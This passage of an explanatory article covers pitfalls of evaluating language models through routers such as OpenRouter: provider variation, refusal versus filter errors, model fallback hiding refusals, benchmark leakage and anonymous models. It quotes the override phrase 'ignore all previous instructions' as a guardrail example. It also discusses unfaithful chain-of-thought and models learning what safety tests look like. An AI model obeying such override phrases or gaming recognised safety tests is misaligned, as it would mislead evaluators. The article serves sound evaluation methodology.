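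The pinned endpoint may also change while keeping the same name. Clark acknowledged that OpenRouter had occasionally seen quality fall when providers adjusted their software. Researchers can cheaply check for such changes by sending the same few dozen questions at the start and end of a study and comparing the answers one by one. This can reveal changes that don't affect the average score, but some answers will differ even if the endpoint hasn't changed, so researchers first need to know how often answers differ between two runs on the same day.

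Providers also withdraw endpoints. On 7 September, seven of the 32 providers with recent benchmark scores for V4 Flash were missing from OpenRouter's list of available endpoints. A study pinned to one of these providers may be impossible to repeat, however carefully the paper described the settings.

Pinning a run to one endpoint lowers availability. In November, the regular endpoints for V4 Flash had uptimes between 96.6% and 100% over three days, and a cheaper "flex" endpoint had 58%. If failures were spread evenly, a 500-question test pinned to the weakest regular endpoint would have about 17 failed first attempts. Retrying them later on the same endpoint is a minor inconvenience, but an outage can be a bigger problem in a long agent run.

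### Self-hosting and the developer's own endpoint

Running the model on controlled hardware solves more of these problems than pinning does. Higton and colleagues got perfect repeatability this way, and researchers can keep the weights and engine for as long as they want. The result still depends on the engine. Pape and colleagues used Transformers as their reference, but with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on one processor it produced about 12 tokens per second, compared with 137 for SGLang. Few people will accept a run that takes eleven times as long, so most self-hosted studies use a faster engine and have to check its defaults. Artificial Analysis publishes the full commands for its reference copies, which others can use as a starting point.

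The developer's own endpoint is easier to use and often a good choice. DeepSeek had the best scores for V4 Flash on both of OpenRouter's tests, and its endpoint for V4 Pro scored slightly above Artificial Analysis's reference. Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, did less well with GLM 5.3 Flash. Five other providers beat its 87.0% on GPQA, and its 73.2% on the airline test was the second-lowest of 17 scores. Some of those differences are probably noise, but the results don't show that the developer always serves its model best. The developer can also change its service without notice.

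Closed models are less affected by the mixing of providers because they have so few. Pinning requests to the developer, or using its API directly, removes that source of variation. The large gaps described above were all in open-weight models. However, batching and software updates also affect closed models, and outsiders can't run a reference copy to measure the effect. For models available only through one company's API, Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the evaluation date and any version fingerprint the service provides, and repeating important evaluations.

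### What users of routers should report

Pape and colleagues also examined how often researchers describe their set-up. They found 9,018 papers from major AI conferences between 2023 and 2025 that used locally run open-weight models. Of the 2,257 published without code, only 36% named the inference engine. Those researchers controlled the machines and could have looked up the engine, but users of a router may lose that information if they don't save it during the run.

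For studies that use a router, Pape and colleagues recommend reporting:

- the router and the version of its API;
- the routing policy;
- the provider and model that answered each request, where the router makes this available;
- whether retries and fallbacks were on.

They also ask researchers to keep the exact request settings and the relevant response metadata. Higton and colleagues also recommend reporting the raw responses. Pape and colleagues want all evaluations to report scores for individual questions alongside the average, so that others can compare two runs question by question. If a researcher can fix neither the route nor the version of the model, the paper should describe its results as time-dependent.

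## Studies that used OpenRouter, and problems specific to safety research

Published studies vary in how much they disclose about routing. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of whether models' written reasoning is faithful, gives the exact OpenRouter names of its twelve models and a table of request settings. Neither list mentions a provider, though results can depend heavily on such details. Higton and colleagues compared 33 providers in their experiment. These two studies may not represent the field.

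### A study of unfaithful reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines a model's written reasoning as faithful if it matches how the model reached its answer. A common test adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert prefers option B, and checks whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. The result matters for safety because developers hope to catch bad behavior by reading models' reasoning.

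*Lie to Me* used several types of hint and reached all twelve models through OpenRouter, among them DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3.5-27B, MiniMax-M2.5 and gpt-oss-120b. OpenRouter returns the reasoning in a field of its own, so the study didn't need separate code for each provider's format. Every model had the same settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 |
| Seed | 103 |
| Maximum output | 32,768 tokens |
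| Reasoning | up to 16,384 tokens |
| Timeout | 300 seconds |
| Retries | up to 5, after waits of 1 to 60 seconds |

The high output limit was a good choice, because it should exclude endpoints that cut a model off early.

If the timeout covers the whole response, a provider must produce about 55 tokens per second to finish 16,384 tokens of reasoning in time, and about 109 to reach the full output limit. Slower providers would time out on the questions that need the most reasoning. Under default routing, a retry could then go to a faster provider, so long and short answers would come from different mixes of providers.

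*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) describes how a timeout can lead to a false finding. The study used a commercial hosting service to run open-weight models, which broke prompts down into structured lists of rules and conditions. DeepSeek V3.1 failed in all 27 logged attempts. Sarkar later withdrew the claim that the model was inaccessible, because the main suspected cause was the study's own timeout. By then the service had retired the model, so Sarkar could no longer test this explanation.

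Provider differences could plausibly change a faithfulness result, because the measurement depends on the reasoning text as well as the answer. Changing the provider nearly halved the average illegibility score in the DeepSeek R1 experiment that nostalgebraist reran. If a provider drops or truncates part of the reasoning, a grader may find no mention of the hint and call the model unfaithful.

Unstable answers can also bias the result. Suppose a study asks 500 questions with and without a hint. The hint changes 50 answers, and the model's reasoning mentions it in 40 of those cases, so the true faithfulness rate is 80%. Suppose 18 of the other 450 answers also change, for unrelated reasons, and 6 of them change to the hinted option. The reasoning will rarely cite a hint that had no effect, so the study would probably count all 6 as unfaithful. The measured rate would then fall to 40 out of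 56, or 71%.

These numbers are invented, and the effect may be smaller. If only 1% of the other answers changed, the measured rate would be about 78%. But small numerical differences have more chances to change the answer when a model reasons at length than when it gives a one-word label, and the instability that Higton and colleagues found varied greatly between models. A ranking of models by faithfulness could therefore partly reflect how stable each model's answers were.

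Pinning both versions of each question to one endpoint prevents answer changes caused by switching providers. Researchers can estimate how often answers still move to the "hinted" option by chance by asking the version without the hint twice.

### Where a refusal comes from

Researchers who test refusals usually want to know what the model does with a harmful request. Through a router, the model may never receive that request. The provider may run its own filter, OpenRouter may flag the prompt, or the customer's account may have a guardrail, a rule that blocks certain content before it reaches any provider. OpenRouter's *Errors and Debugging* describes how the service reports most of these cases:

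| What happened | What the researcher receives |
|---|---|
| The model declines in ordinary text | A normal answer |
| The provider marks a completed answer as a refusal | A successful response with a refusal field and the finish reason `content_filter` |
| The provider reports the model's refusal as an error | Error 403, type `refusal` |
| A filter at the provider or OpenRouter blocks the input or output | Error 403, type `content_policy_violation` |
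| A guardrail on the customer's account blocks the prompt | Error 403, with the reason for the block |
| The account or key has spent its budget | Error 403, with the amounts |
| The model spends its whole output limit on reasoning | A successful but empty response with the finish reason `length` |

The error number alone is not a reliable way to identify refusals. A program that counts every 403 as a refusal would include requests that failed because the budget ran out, making the model appear more cautious than it is. The finish reason `content_filter` is also misleading, because in the common chat format it can accompany a refusal by the model itself. The error type and the refusal field are more reliable. For policy errors, OpenRouter also names the company that declined the request and includes its original message.

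Older code may need changing because an earlier version of OpenRouter's *Errors and Debugging* listed both refusals and filter blocks under error 400, the same number as for a malformed request.

An OpenRouter response can contain an error even when its HTTP status is 200, meaning "OK". OpenRouter sends that status as soon as a provider accepts the request, and reports any later failure in the response body. A filter can therefore stop an answer halfway through without changing the status. In a jailbreak test, an answer that the filter cut off after the model began to comply is hard to score, because the model failed to refuse but the user received only part of the harmful text. Researchers can record both facts by scoring the model and the whole service separately.

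A score should include the effect of filters if the study is about what the public can get from a particular service, but not if it is about an open-weight model's training, since anyone can download the weights and run them without the filter.

Routing requests to several providers can mix the model's own refusals with a provider's filtering. Suppose a model refuses 60% of a set of harmful requests by itself, and one provider's filter blocks 80%, including everything the model would refuse. If that provider gets half the traffic and the rest is unfiltered, the measured refusal rate is 70%, which describes neither the model alone nor the filtered service. Fallback could change the rate again, because OpenRouter tries a backup provider when an attempt fails before producing output. If a filter's block counts as such a failure, an unfiltered provider may handle the request instead. The rate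 would then return to 60%, and no refusals would be visible from the filtered provider.

OpenRouter says its model data include a flag for whether a model's top provider moderates content. The flag is a useful first check, but it covers only that provider. A more direct test is to send the same harmful requests to several pinned endpoints and compare the error types.

Account guardrails are a particular problem for tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. In OpenRouter's example, a guardrail blocks a prompt containing "ignore all previous instructions", a typical phrase in such attacks. If a laboratory leaves this guardrail on, its test may measure the guardrail instead of the model. Customers can request extra routing metadata, which lists the guardrails that ran and the patterns they matched.

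Even with these distinctions, a refusal rate depends on how the provider runs the model. In the jailbreak test, for example, results differed by 8.9 points between inference engines.

### When a different model answers

Model fallback can hide refusals altogether. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* lists moderation flags, overlong prompts, rate limits and downtime among the errors that trigger a switch to the next model on a request's list.

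In a test with 100 harmful requests, moderation might block 90 for the main model, and the substitute might answer 70 of those 90. A researcher who checks only whether an answer came back would then report 20 refusals for the main model instead of 90. This error is easier to mistake for a real result than one in a test of ordinary questions, where poor answers from the substitute might make the score suspiciously low.

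The response includes the name of the model that OpenRouter used, and OpenRouter charges that model's price. Researchers could detect a substitution by comparing this name with the requested one for every item, but listing only one model in the request is simpler.

Code that uses the `fallbacks` parameter in Anthropic's API can behave differently on OpenRouter. OpenRouter's version of Anthropic's message format accepts a parameter of the same shape, with up to three substitute models, but OpenRouter handles the switching itself and changes models after rate limits and outages as well as refusals. A researcher who wanted to study only what happens after a refusal would also get cases where a rate limit or outage caused the switch.

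By default, OpenRouter tries all endpoints of the first listed model before moving to the next. If a request sorts by price or speed and sets `partition` to `none`, OpenRouter instead ranks the endpoints of all listed models together, so the cheapest or fastest model may answer even if the first model has not returned an error. This can be useful in an application that accepts any of the listed models, but it should not be used to evaluate a particular model.

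Some of OpenRouter's examples use model names such as `~anthropic/claude-sonnet-latest`, which, as the word "latest" suggests, are not tied to one version. A study should request a specific version and save the model name that OpenRouter returns.

### Who keeps the test questions

An unpublished benchmark loses much of its value if its questions enter a model's training data. A model trained on them may remember the answers, or learn what a safety test looks like and what response is expected. Running the benchmark can expose its questions even if researchers keep them off the public web.

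OpenRouter permits this by default, because the `data_collection` setting starts at `allow`, which includes providers that store prompts and may train on them. Default routing can spread 500 questions over many providers, so several companies may each keep part of the test. Setting `data_collection` to `deny` limits requests to providers that don't collect user data. Customers can also opt their whole account out of providers that train on prompts, but OpenRouter has separate switches for paid and free models, and a laboratory should check both.

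The `zdr` setting, short for zero data retention, is meant to limit requests to endpoints that don't routinely store prompts or answers after processing. It has several exceptions, which OpenRouter documents:

- **Storage to prevent abuse.** Some endpoints may keep any prompt or answer for this purpose, though not for training. Unless the customer chooses otherwise, a `zdr` request can use these endpoints on self-serve accounts but not on enterprise accounts.
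- **Tools and plugins.** The setting covers the companies that run models. A web search service, for example, may keep the queries that an agent sends during a test.
- **Prompt caching.** OpenRouter does not count a provider's temporary in-memory copy of a prompt as retention.
- **Child sexual abuse material.** OpenRouter announced that from 27 October 2026 it would screen all requests for this, including `zdr` traffic, and might keep flagged content for review and legal reporting.

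The exception for abuse prevention matters more to safety researchers than to most customers. Since 18 October, Google has required this exception for its models on Vertex, its cloud service, where it may keep prompts for up to 90 days if its safety classifiers flag them. A set of questions about weapons or malware is likely to trigger those classifiers. Researchers can exclude such endpoints by choosing "ZDR only" in their account settings, but they then lose access to some models.

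OpenRouter itself does not store prompts by default, apart from the abuse and legal exceptions. According to OpenRouter, customers can get a 1% discount by letting it use their prompts and answers to improve its product. That saves $10 on a $1,000 evaluation, which is too little to justify sharing an unpublished test. OpenRouter also samples a small number of prompts and sorts them into categories. For customers who haven't opted in, it uses a model with a zero-retention policy to assign the categories and stores them anonymously.

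These settings depend on what providers tell OpenRouter, and customers can't inspect the providers' machines to check. In its routing documentation, OpenRouter describes the policy labels as its "best knowledge" and not a definitive source. If it can't establish a provider's policy, it assumes, to be safe, that the provider stores prompts and trains on them.

The grader needs the same provider restrictions as the tested model. In a test with free-form answers, the grading prompt often contains both the question and the reference answer. A researcher who restricts the tested model but leaves the grader on default settings could send the entire answer key to a provider that trains on it.

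Privacy settings also change the measurement, because they remove providers from the pool. Pinning an endpoint with a suitable policy protects the questions and fixes the provider, and the request fails if the endpoint doesn't meet the restrictions. For the most sensitive questions, running an open-weight model on the researcher's own hardware is better, because no outside company receives them. With closed models, researchers may want to send only part of the test and keep the rest for later.

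### Anonymous models

Developers sometimes use OpenRouter to test a model before attaching their name to it. Ox Alpha appeared on 20 August 2026 as a free model for coding and long agent tasks, with a context window of about a million tokens. OpenRouter's listing, *Ox Alpha*, described the developer and operator only as a third party that had chosen to remain anonymous. The provider kept all prompts and answers. The listing stated that the provider did not train on them, but users had to rely on that promise without knowing who had made it.

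Two days later, Constantin (2026), in *A free AI model is winning over developers*, reported competing theories about who had built Ox Alpha. The leading theory was that it came from Z.ai, which had tested an earlier model anonymously, while an analysis of how Ox Alpha split text into tokens pointed to Microsoft. A researcher who published a test that weekend could have reported the name `stealth/ox-alpha`, the date and the request settings, but not the developer, the model's size or whether the weights would ever be available.

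Ox Alpha had one provider, so every request went to the same company and routing was not the difficulty. But the researcher did not know what the system was, and the provider could change or withdraw it without readers knowing what had changed.

On 26 August, Z.ai released Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) gave the model's size as 320 billion parameters, of which it uses 18 billion at a time. TechNode reported that the weights were available on Hugging Face. This was fortunate for anyone who had tested Ox Alpha, because others could now test a named model and keep a copy.

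A new run would still not be an exact replication. Nobody outside Z.ai can confirm that the preview used the released weights, the same precision or the same engine. The GPQA scores of GLM 5.3 Flash also differed widely between providers. A different safety result in a later run could therefore come from a change to the model between preview and release or from a difference in how the new provider ran it.

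Anonymous names can also distort comparisons. A study that included both Ox Alpha and GLM-5.3-Flash would appear to compare two models, but they were probably two versions or copies of one. The same could happen with Space Bunny Alpha, which a later version of OpenRouter's page *Ox Alpha* identifies as MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Its free preview has ended, and OpenRouter directs users to the named version.

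The terms of use also make anonymous models a poor choice for unpublished safety tests, even when access is free. OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), updated on 14 September, after Ox Alpha's preview, allows OpenRouter or the developer to remove an anonymous model at any time without notice. It forbids users to bypass safety measures, which would rule out most jailbreak tests. It also forbids them to publish "confidential technical information" about a model's performance, without specifying whether an ordinary benchmark score counts. Some listings permit training on users' prompts, which the agreement treats as given in exchange for free access.

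Named models also disappear. In Sarkar's study, the hosting service withdrew four of the eight tested models within ten weeks. When Sarkar later tried a different kind of prompt, only four models appeared in both experiments. They ranked similarly in both (correlation 0.80), but four models were too few to rule out chance (p = 0.20). The withdrawn models at least had names and known developers, so another researcher could look for copies elsewhere.
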